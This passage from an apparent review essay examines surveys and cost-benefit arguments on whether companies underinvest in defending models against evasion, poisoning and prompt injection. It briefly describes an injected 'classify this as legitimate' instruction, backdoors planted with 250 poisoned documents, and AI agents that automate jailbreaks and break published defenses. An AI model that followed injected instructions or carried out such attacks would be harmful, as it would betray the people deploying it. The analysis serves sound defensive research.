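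Evasion and prompt injection can overlap. Evasion usually makes a classifier give a wrong answer, while prompt injection makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. If a company uses a language model as its spam filter and a spammer adds the sentence "Classify this message as legitimate" to an email, the attack is both. A respondent who has met this attack might report it under either name, or under both.

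The term "poisoning" has also widened beyond tampering with training data. The company in the study did not train its own models, so an attacker could poison its system in that narrower sense only by reaching the model supplier's training data. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used the term for injecting manipulated data into any workflow that uses a language model, and they counted incoming e-mail attachments as a possible route. Polls that use the term "data poisoning" without defining it may therefore combine two risks that need different defenses.

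Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and filled in a questionnaire. They consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have found the cloud services leak on its own. This suggests that some developers of language model products know as little about attacks as the data scientists whom Mink and colleagues interviewed. But all seven worked on one product and were judging threats the researchers had already selected.

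### How experts rated 68 security projects

In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues tried to rank what the whole field should do next. The study, from the AI security testing company Irregular and the research organization RAND, focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

The researchers invited 30 senior experts to preliminary interviews, and five took part. Two worked for governments, one in industry and two for nonprofits or independently. The researchers compiled 60 possible projects from these interviews. They then recruited 14 people for a workshop through professional networks and individual invitations. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants proposed more projects, and the final list had 68 after the researchers removed duplicates.

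Workshop participants rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points, to reflect the descriptions in the scoring guide, and averaged them. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers searched for existing work on it. They calculated cost-effectiveness as:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

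The paper scores 20 projects, none of them specifically about making models robust to evasion or protecting them from poisoning. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, with 46.89 points. Sharing threat intelligence with AI companies came second (46.75), and rules for what agents may do came third (46.00). The most cost-effective project was a public collection of security guidance and training materials.

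Some of the 20 projects could still help against the older attacks. For instance, red-teaming standards could include tests with adversarial examples. Gekker and colleagues also mention poisoning as a threat to valuable AI systems and propose testing how well agents resist prompt injection.

Evasion and poisoning do not appear in the published scores, but this is weak evidence that the experts considered them unimportant, because the scoring favors projects that a few people rate extremely highly. If all 14 participants had given a project on poisoning a 4, it would have scored 10 points, less than 19 of the 20 published projects. A project that received five 5s and nine 3s would have scored 36.4 and reached the top ten, despite its lower average rating (3.7).

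A single rating could also change a project's rank substantially. Participants could skip projects, and an average of 46.89 is possible only if exactly nine of the 14 rated the deterrence strategy. If one of the nine had changed a 4 to a 5, the average would have risen by 10 points, and less than 12 points separated first place from tenth. A project on robustness could therefore have missed the top ten because of one person's rating, or nobody may have proposed one.

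The cost-effectiveness formula gives lower scores to projects on subjects that many people already study. A project with an importance of 30 and an effort of 3 scores 10 if nobody else is working on it, but only 1 if nine other efforts exist. Researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial machine learning, so a project on it could score poorly even if every expert thought it vital. The formula is useful to a funder deciding where one more project would help most, but not to a bank deciding whether to protect its fraud model.

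The study's definition of AI security also explains part of the result. Gekker and colleagues write that early work on fooling classifiers and poisoning data assumed that models were narrow components with limited tasks, such as recognizing images or detecting fraud. Their agenda covers the theft of model parameters, the use of AI in cyberattacks, and agents that attack the computers they run on. These priorities make sense for companies that develop frontier models, but the practitioners in the earlier surveys mostly worked with narrow components, which many businesses still use.

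The paper discloses that Irregular also had a commercial interest in the outcome. The company sells red teaming and security assessments, and the recommendations include standards for both. Its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method or the recommendations favored Irregular.

### Attackers and auditors in finance

Banks have more reason than most firms to expect people to manipulate their models. In *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) studied how banks use AI for threat intelligence, which means collecting and analyzing information about attackers. They interviewed four people at banks and two consultants in February and March 2025, then surveyed 14 people online, eight of whom worked in finance and three in IT.

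One interviewee, the leader of a cyber defense team, said the team would not rely on AI for high-stakes monitoring without clear safeguards against poisoning and manipulation. Its analysts continued to use conventional rules. This response would be easy to miss in a survey of defenses, because keeping a model away from important decisions reduces the harm an attacker can do without protecting the model itself.

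Other obstacles got more attention. Interviewees complained about incomplete data from many separate systems, a shortage of people who understood both security and machine learning, and alerts that nobody could explain to an auditor. In the survey, half of respondents called trust in AI recommendations a major challenge, and 43% said the same of data problems. The questionnaire also included a question on whether adversarial attacks were a major challenge for adopting AI, but the paper does not report the answers, so a direct comparison is not possible.

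One of Karaosman and colleagues' four main findings is that the models themselves lack security, with little monitoring and too few tests against attacks. They recommend that banks test models for evasion and poisoning before release, where relevant, and check them regularly afterward. These checks would also produce records for auditors, so a bank could justify part of the cost without first proving that anyone had attacked its models.

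### Checks before deployment and defenses in use

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) to ask businesses about defenses. In January and February 2024, interviewers spoke by telephone to 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, 50 in each of seven industry groups, and asked for the person responsible for cybersecurity. They called 10,924 businesses to get these interviews, though many did not qualify because they had no plans for AI. Large and medium-sized firms were overrepresented, and DSIT did not weight the answers to correct for this, so the results don't represent British business as a whole.

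Of the 239 businesses that already used AI, 40% said they had security measures specifically for it. Another 47% had none, and 13% did not know. The interviewers then asked businesses that had or planned such measures to describe them.

| Practice | Share of the 150 businesses |
|---|---|
| Firewalls for AI | 27% |
| Not sharing personal data with third parties | 19% |
| An external provider | 9% |
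| Logins and passwords | 7% |
| Policies on use | 7% |
| AI that detects signs of an attack | 5% |
| Did not know | 29% |

None of these answers refers to testing a model with adversarial examples or checking where its training data came from. "Firewalls for AI" could mean a filter that blocks malicious prompts, or the ordinary firewall around the company's network. According to DSIT's technical report, interviewers listened to the respondent and could then tick this phrase from a few ready-made answers, so the respondent's own description is lost. AI that detects attacks is a use of AI for security and may do nothing to protect the company's other models.

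Some businesses without special AI security practices gave reasons that could be sound. Fourteen percent said they used AI for nothing sensitive, and 10% said their general security already covered AI. However, 14% had not considered AI security or did not know enough about it.

Older kinds of AI were also still common among the businesses surveyed. Of the 239 businesses that used AI, 94 (39%) used machine learning, and about half of those had done so for more than three years. The report's summary gives 27%, which is correct only as a share of all 350 businesses, including those not yet using AI.

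The interviews for DSIT's newer *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) took place between August and December 2025. According to Intertek's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026*, 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of that group had practices to manage its risks. This figure and the earlier 40% cover different groups, so they don't show a fall. The 40% covers only businesses that already used AI, in selected industries and with many large firms, while the 24% includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet.

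In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, 64% of organizations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Forty percent reviewed the tools periodically, and 24% assessed them only once.

An "assessment" may not involve attacking the model. A company could ask its supplier about passwords and data storage, then truthfully tell the Forum that it had assessed the tool. This helps explain why the Forum's figure was 64% even though 71% of organizations in the IANS survey of security chiefs had never tested their AI systems against attacks. The Forum's respondents may also have worked for organizations that were better prepared than the average company.

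### Two questions about incidents

Reported incident rates depend even more on question wording. The government's 2024 survey and the finance study both included questions about experience of incidents, but those questions cover different events.

| | DSIT | Karaosman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Has your organisation identified a vulnerability or been breached" because of "the AI service deployed in your infrastructure"? | "Have you already encountered adversarial AI threats (e.g., evasion, data poisoning)?" |
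| Who answered | Businesses that outsourced the development of their AI | 14 people, mostly in security jobs |
| Result | 4% breached, another 11% found a vulnerability | 35.7% had encountered such threats |

The British question covers any weakness or breach that resulted from an AI service, whatever the method. The finance question names two attacks on models, but respondents need only have "encountered" such threats, so they could answer yes after seeing a failed attempt, an authorized test or a client's incident. They could also take "adversarial AI threats" to include attacks that use AI, and the study's interview guide lists deepfakes as an example alongside poisoning and evasion.

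A hypothetical bank shows how far the answers can diverge.

| Event at the bank | Answer to the British question | Answer to the finance question |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster alters a payslip so that a model accepts it | Probably no | Yes |
| An intruder with a stolen password copies data from the AI supplier | Yes, a breach | Probably no |
| A tester finds that hidden instructions can redirect the bank's chatbot | Yes, a vulnerability | Possibly |
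| A caller imitates a manager with a cloned voice | No | Possibly |

Only the first event, in which a fraudster deceives a bank's model, is an evasion attack on a predictive model. The British question would probably miss it, because few people would call it a breach of the bank's infrastructure.

Both results also come from very few respondents. The British percentages are consistent with one breach and three vulnerabilities among 27 businesses, although the report elsewhere counts 35 that outsourced development. The 95% confidence interval for one case in 27 runs from under 1% to almost 20%. Businesses that only bought ready-made products, such as a ChatGPT subscription, were not asked this question.

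In the finance study, 35.7% is five of 14 respondents, with a confidence interval from about 16% to 61%. The researchers sent the survey to the organizations where they had interviewed people, so two colleagues may have reported the same event. The paper's abstract gives the share as 28.6%, but in the results that figure is for a different question, about misuse of customer-facing AI systems such as chatbots.

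Respondents in the finance study did not have to describe what they had encountered, so nobody can tell how many of the five reported encounters were attacks on models. Grosse and colleagues asked for descriptions in their survey of 139 practitioners, and the share reporting an attack on machine learning fell from 17.3% to 3.6% after descriptions ruled out some cases. If the same proportion were ruled out in finance, about one of the five would remain. The true number could be higher, because the finance question named evasion and poisoning, while the earlier one asked about any "circumvention".

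### Why security vendors can report higher rates

Companies that sell AI security products also publish polls, which can show far higher incident rates than academic surveys. A broad definition of an "AI breach" is often enough to produce the difference, even if all the answers are genuine. Suppose that 4 of 100 companies have suffered evasion or poisoning attacks, another 20 have had an employee paste confidential data into a public chatbot, and another 15 have received fraudulent emails written with AI. A poll could report an incident rate of 4%, 24% or 39%, depending on which of these events it counts.

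Phishing could raise the number of reported AI attacks especially quickly. It affected 38% of UK businesses in the government's latest survey, according to the summary *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* on a business advice site. Recipients usually can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write a message, so respondents who suspect AI was used may count ordinary phishing as an AI attack.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. Academic surveys often question an engineer about one project, while business polls tend to question executives about a whole company. Suppose a company has ten AI projects, each with an independent 4% chance of having suffered an attack. An engineer on one project would accurately report an attack 4% of the time, and an executive who knew about all ten would accurately report at least one 34% of the time (1 − 0.96^10). In practice, the executive may hear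 about incidents secondhand and be less able to say whether the attacker fooled a model or stole a password.

Vendors also gain from a high figure, because a company that believes most of its competitors have suffered AI breaches is more likely to buy protection. A vendor can ask a broad question, recruit people who already worry about AI security, and put the most alarming answer in the headline. Readers can check for this if the vendor publishes its questionnaire and explains how it recruited its respondents, as DSIT did.

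Salivio (2026), in *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness*, reported that security specialists doubted whether the latest government survey matched the scale of AI-driven threats. Many such specialists work for firms that sell protection, but that doesn't make every criticism of low figures wrong. As NCC Group's *News reaction UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk* points out, the survey itself acknowledges that it probably underestimates incidents in general, because it includes only those that organizations noticed and were willing to report.

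Press coverage can also misreport a survey's measure of concern as an incident rate. The World Economic Forum reported that 34% of respondents were concerned about data leaks through generative AI. ITPro's *Supply chain and AI security in the spotlight for cyber leaders* reported that just over a third had "experienced" such leaks.

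## Whether low priority is a mistake

Few of the companies in these surveys protect their models against deliberate attacks, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame a lack of knowledge and poor organization. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, for example, argues that poor standards and low awareness make a system's security depend on what individual practitioners happen to know. The obstacles Mink and colleagues found in their interviews fit this view. Other researchers think companies are right to make this a low priority, because attackers have easier ways to get what they want.

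Those who think low priority is a mistake and those who defend it cite the same surveys. Apruzzese and colleagues list five studies from 2020 to 2022 in which practitioners gave adversarial attacks little attention, then defend much of that judgment. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) cite Microsoft's finding that only six of 28 organizations were ready to assign staff to the problem. They conclude that most companies should not start by making their models robust.

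Practitioners who know little about adversarial machine learning can still be right to give it low priority. But a low number of attacks doesn't prove that anyone weighed the risk.

### Attackers who use simpler methods

Apruzzese and colleagues, who included employees of Meta and the security firm Norton, based much of their argument on companies' experience. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defense. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behavior, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack.

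A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. An attacker who needs hundreds of automated queries to refine an adversarial example would probably trigger the first layer before reaching the model. But a firm much smaller than Facebook, with a single model behind a public interface, may have none of these layers.

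The team's second case was the commercial phishing detector, which marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. The researchers went through about half of these pages, stopping once they had 100 possible adversarial examples. Of these examples, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping. Six left out both the name and the logo.

This is good evidence that real attackers use crude tricks, but weaker evidence that they rarely use sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed a calculated attack that made the detector confidently classify a phishing page as harmless. They also acknowledge that they can't tell from a finished page how the attacker made it.

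The third case was a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42, while one person working alone used 608 and finished on day 12. A criminal might well prefer the faster attack, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The gap in days overstates the difference in effort, though, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. The contest also gives defenders some reason to worry, since one outsider beat all seven detectors in under two weeks.

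Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar economic argument in 2022. Berlin wrote that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious pattern, not calculating an adversarial example. Since plenty of common attacks already got past detection, Berlin asked, "why prioritize this one?"

Academic research offered companies limited help with that question. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021:

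- 63% ran their tests on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.
- 89% considered only deep learning, which uses large neural networks, although many companies use simpler models.
- 20% experimented on real machine learning systems.
- 27% did not mention costs at all.

These figures show that the papers are a poor guide to an average company's risk, but attacks can still work against real products. In one of the reviewed papers, researchers made real automated cars stop by showing them a flat "phantom" of a person. The cars behaved as designed, because their developers had given priority to anything shaped like a human.

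*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the economic argument to software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders normally can't see such a model's parameters or query it, and the paper argues that most defenses against calculated attacks are too expensive for the protection they give. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that real cases are lacking, so it adds no new evidence on how often such attacks happen.

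### Managing the risk around the model

Raff and colleagues ask what a company can do without changing its model. They first rate how plausible each kind of attack is.

| Attack | Attacker with little or partial knowledge | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |
| Model stealing or recovering training data | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |

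"Solvable" means that effective remedies exist that don't require a robust model, such as differential privacy for training data. Attacks that need full knowledge are "impractical" because someone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the medical record instead.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and the poisoning rating is the most doubtful. In Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 practitioners, one respondent described data labelers who sabotaged their work. Souly and colleagues later found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

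Raff and colleagues suggest countering poisoning by attaching a digital signature to each training example and its label, so that any later change can be detected. A signature would not stop a dishonest labeler from signing a wrong label, so the researchers also recommend having several people label each item. They suggest countering evasion by requiring a payment card or a security key to use the model, adding hand-written rules, and retraining regularly so that an attack eventually stops working.

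Raff and colleagues then apply these ideas to eight published cases, most from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. In one case, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's facial recognition checks and fraudulently obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required fingerprints or in-person registration rather than a more robust face model.

The antivirus product Cylance was harder to protect. Researchers extracted a list of approved text strings from the software and added them to malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. The company could not keep attackers away from its model because it had installed the model on customers' computers. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable defenses in such cases.

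Their advice is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. They recommend that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others assess their models and make the most exposed ones robust. They advise other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

### When a defense pays

Apruzzese and colleagues want companies to estimate the likelihood of an attack from its cost and benefit to the attacker, then weigh the expected damage against the cost of a defense. For a single year, the rule can be written as:

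(q₀ − q₁) × L > C + N × z × e

Here q₀ is the probability of a successful attack without the defense, q₁ the probability with it, and L the loss from an attack. C is the cost of building and running the defense. The last term is the cost of lost accuracy, where N is the number of ordinary inputs, z the increase in the error rate, and e the cost of one additional error.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to assess 100,000 claims a year. All the numbers here are invented. Adversarial training would cost 20,000 euros a year and raise the error rate by half a percentage point, adding 500 errors. At 40 euros each, these errors would cost another 20,000 euros, so the defense would cost 40,000 euros a year in total. A successful attack would cost the insurer 1 million euros.

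| Starting point | Chance of attack without training | Chance with training | Expected saving (euros) | Worth 40,000 euros? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 6% | 1% | 50,000 | Yes |
| Lower risk | 4% | 1% | 30,000 | No |
| Higher risk, after adding staff checks | 3% | 0% | 30,000 | No |

A difference of two percentage points in the original risk reverses the decision. The last row shows why Raff and colleagues prefer to start with measures outside the model. If staff checks on large claims cut the risk from 6% to 3%, adversarial training is no longer worth its cost, even if it eliminates the remaining risk.

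The surveys are not precise enough to settle a decision like this. In the survey of 139 practitioners, 3.6% described an attack on machine learning, with a confidence interval from about 1.5% to 8%. The insurer would break even at an original risk of 5%, which is well inside that range. The 3.6% figure also covers attacks from any time and includes attacks that may have caused little damage, so it is not an estimate of q₀.

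Raff and colleagues use a similar rule for individual predictions. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the robust model is better when:

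z < A × p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the company can accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Real losses are usually larger. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained image models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the test. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a two-point loss as insurance against attacks, but that a ten-point loss could make a model unusable.

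The assumption that robust models stop nearly all attacks is also generous. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the robust models lost an average of 8.5 points on ordinary images and still got only 46.7% of attacked images right. Putting both figures into the calculation gives:

p = 0.085 / (0.467 + 0.085) ≈ 15%

The robust model would be the better choice only if at least about 15% of all inputs were attacks. If a successful attack did 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. Both results depend on an attacker using the strong method in Bunzel's benchmark, which makes small calculated changes to pixels. A model trained to resist those changes may still fail when someone crops a logo.

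These calculations give many companies a good reason not to use adversarial training. They matter little for query logs or staff checks, which don't affect the model's accuracy. A survey finding that a company does no monitoring is therefore much stronger evidence of a mistake than a finding that it does no adversarial training.

### Attacks that go uncounted

To apply either rule, a company needs some idea of how often it is attacked. None of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored a deployed model for attacks. A company that gives attacks low priority can fail to look for them, then keep the priority low because it has seen none.

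Public records can also miss attacks. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search like this would miss an evasion attack that a journalist had described only as fraud. By March 2026, the database had grown to 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, but most contained only basic information, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

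In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) tried to fill this gap by collecting 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new ones. They found that many resulted from ignoring established good practice in security and privacy, which supports the view that companies should fix ordinary weaknesses first. They thought access control might help somewhat against direct attacks on AI, but found little research on what good practice against such attacks would be.

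The collection was also meant to help explain attackers' motives, but published incidents were a poor source because they leave out crucial details about the affected company and what it used the AI for. Without those details, another company can't easily judge whether the same attacker would be interested in it. The 32 incidents also can't show how common attacks are, because nobody knows how many systems they came from.

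*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* compares nine incident databases as of July 2026 and finds that few cover AI security and most rely on public media reports. It lists only the 2024 collection as using anonymous reports. The paper's proposed reporting form has since become the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body, so better records may follow.

For AI agents, the newest figures support giving adversarial attacks low priority. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in real use. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injection. Another 89 incidents were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. But the catalog may undercount real attacks, because some harms are harder for victims to notice. The most common harm in real use was data loss, with 32 cases, and a company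 is more likely to notice missing files than a hidden instruction that copied them.

A company that doesn't monitor for attacks can't rule out undetected ones, but that doesn't show they exist. Raff and colleagues recommend that every company regularly check a random sample of predictions against carefully verified answers. If 3,000 randomly chosen predictions contain no successful attack, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1% (0.999^3000 ≈ 5%). A rate that low would be enough to reject the ImageNet model above, even if an attack cost 100 times as much as an ordinary error. But at a rate just under 0.1%, a company that makes a million predictions a month would still suffer almost 1,000 successful attacks a month.

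If the hypothetical insurer considers risks of 4% and 6% equally likely, the expected saving from adversarial training is 40,000 euros, exactly its cost. If the insurer knew the true risk, it would buy adversarial training only at 6%, where it gains 10,000 euros. There is a 50% chance of that, so knowing the risk is worth up to 5,000 euros a year. Mink and colleagues' recommendation to begin with lightweight monitoring therefore makes sense even to someone who doubts that most companies need robust models.

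### Rare but large losses

Surveys of this size can easily miss attacks that are rare but very expensive. Suppose an attack hits one company in 1,000 each year and costs 50 million euros. The expected loss is 50,000 euros per company a year, more than the insurer's defense would cost. But a random sample of 139 companies would have about an 87% chance (0.999^139) of including no victim from the past year.

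An average also doesn't distinguish a loss a company can absorb from one that would bankrupt it. A small lender might sensibly pay more than its expected loss to avoid ruin, as people do when they insure a house. Raff and colleagues accept that an attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. A bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but if the borrower was an organized criminal, the money may already have been moved abroad.

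This reply has a limit, because a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any defense. A company needs a plausible account of how the attack would cause that loss. Even then, a cap on automatic payments may reduce the damage more cheaply than a robust model.

### Attackers who adapt

The argument for low priority depends on easier attacks remaining available. Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option.

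*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) examines this process by assigning a cost to each change a phisher could make to a website. The lowest-cost change largely determined the cost of evasion, whichever type of model the detector used. Doubling the cost of superficial changes raised the median cost of evasion from 2 to 4 units. Blocking the most useful changes made some pages impossible to disguise but did not raise the cost for the others. These results support closing off the lowest-cost changes first and then reconsidering the risk, although the costs were the researchers' assumptions rather than prices criminals paid.

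Attackers can adapt without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes, keep the ones that work best, and repeat. A company that dismisses evasion because it believes criminals lack mathematical skill may be overlooking this simpler method.

AI tools have also reduced the skill an attacker needs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defenses against adversarial images, given the paper and the code. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real research implementations. Another, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of 24 simplified versions written for teaching but only 13% of the real ones. Those models are now several generations old, so the results probably understate what current agents can do.

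More recent work has concentrated on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from existing attacks and repeatedly improved them without human help. The resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 earlier methods at prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). The algorithms need access to a model's parameters, but attacks developed on some models also worked on another. In *AutoRISE* (2026), two runs of automated jailbreaking research cost about $116 and took 15.4 hours, and testing the results on a further model cost $1 to $3.

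AI has therefore made attacks on language models cheaper to develop. There is less evidence of this for fraud detectors, medical classifiers and cameras on vehicles. An agent can write attack code, but somebody still has to obtain suitable data or put an object in front of a sensor. Berlin's argument looks weaker than it did in 2022, because it relied on the cost of engineering an attack tool, and AI agents now write software well.

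Ordinary attacks may be getting cheaper at the same time. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured the cost of using AI agents for conventional security tasks, offensive and defensive. In the defensive test, investigating security incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points for about $29. Some of the newest models refused many of the offensive tasks, which limits how much they help an attacker.

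If AI lowers all these costs by the same percentage, the attacks keep the same order by cost, but more of them become profitable. Suppose a phishing campaign costs a criminal 1,000 euros, an attack on a model costs 10,000 euros, and either would bring in 5,000 euros. At first only phishing is profitable. If AI cuts both costs by 90%, phishing is still cheaper, but the attack on the model is profitable too. A criminal who can't get past the company's e-mail filter would then have a reason to attack the model.

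### Which premises the surveys support

Each side's argument combines claims that the surveys can support with others that they did not test.

| Claim | Survey evidence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary security incidents are more common than attacks on models | Some support: among 139 practitioners, ten described ordinary incidents and five described attacks on machine learning |
| Outsiders can't reach most models | Partial support: about a third of 271 respondents allowed the access that black-box evasion needs |
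| Existing measures around the model stop attacks | Untested: nine of 15 interviewees believed their defenses worked, but nobody checked |
| Many practitioners don't know about the attacks | Good support: 24% of 83 recognized none of the four described to them |
| Practitioners who learned about the attacks would build defenses | Untested: people who had taken a course were more concerned, but the link with defenses was borderline |
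| More defenses would save companies money | Untested: no survey compared losses from attacks with the cost of preventing them |

The reasons respondents gave reveal mistakes better than the number of defenses does. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 11 people dismissed evasion because outsiders had no access to their data or model. That reasoning is wrong if customers can submit inputs. Some of them could still be right to give evasion low priority, but they would need a different reason.
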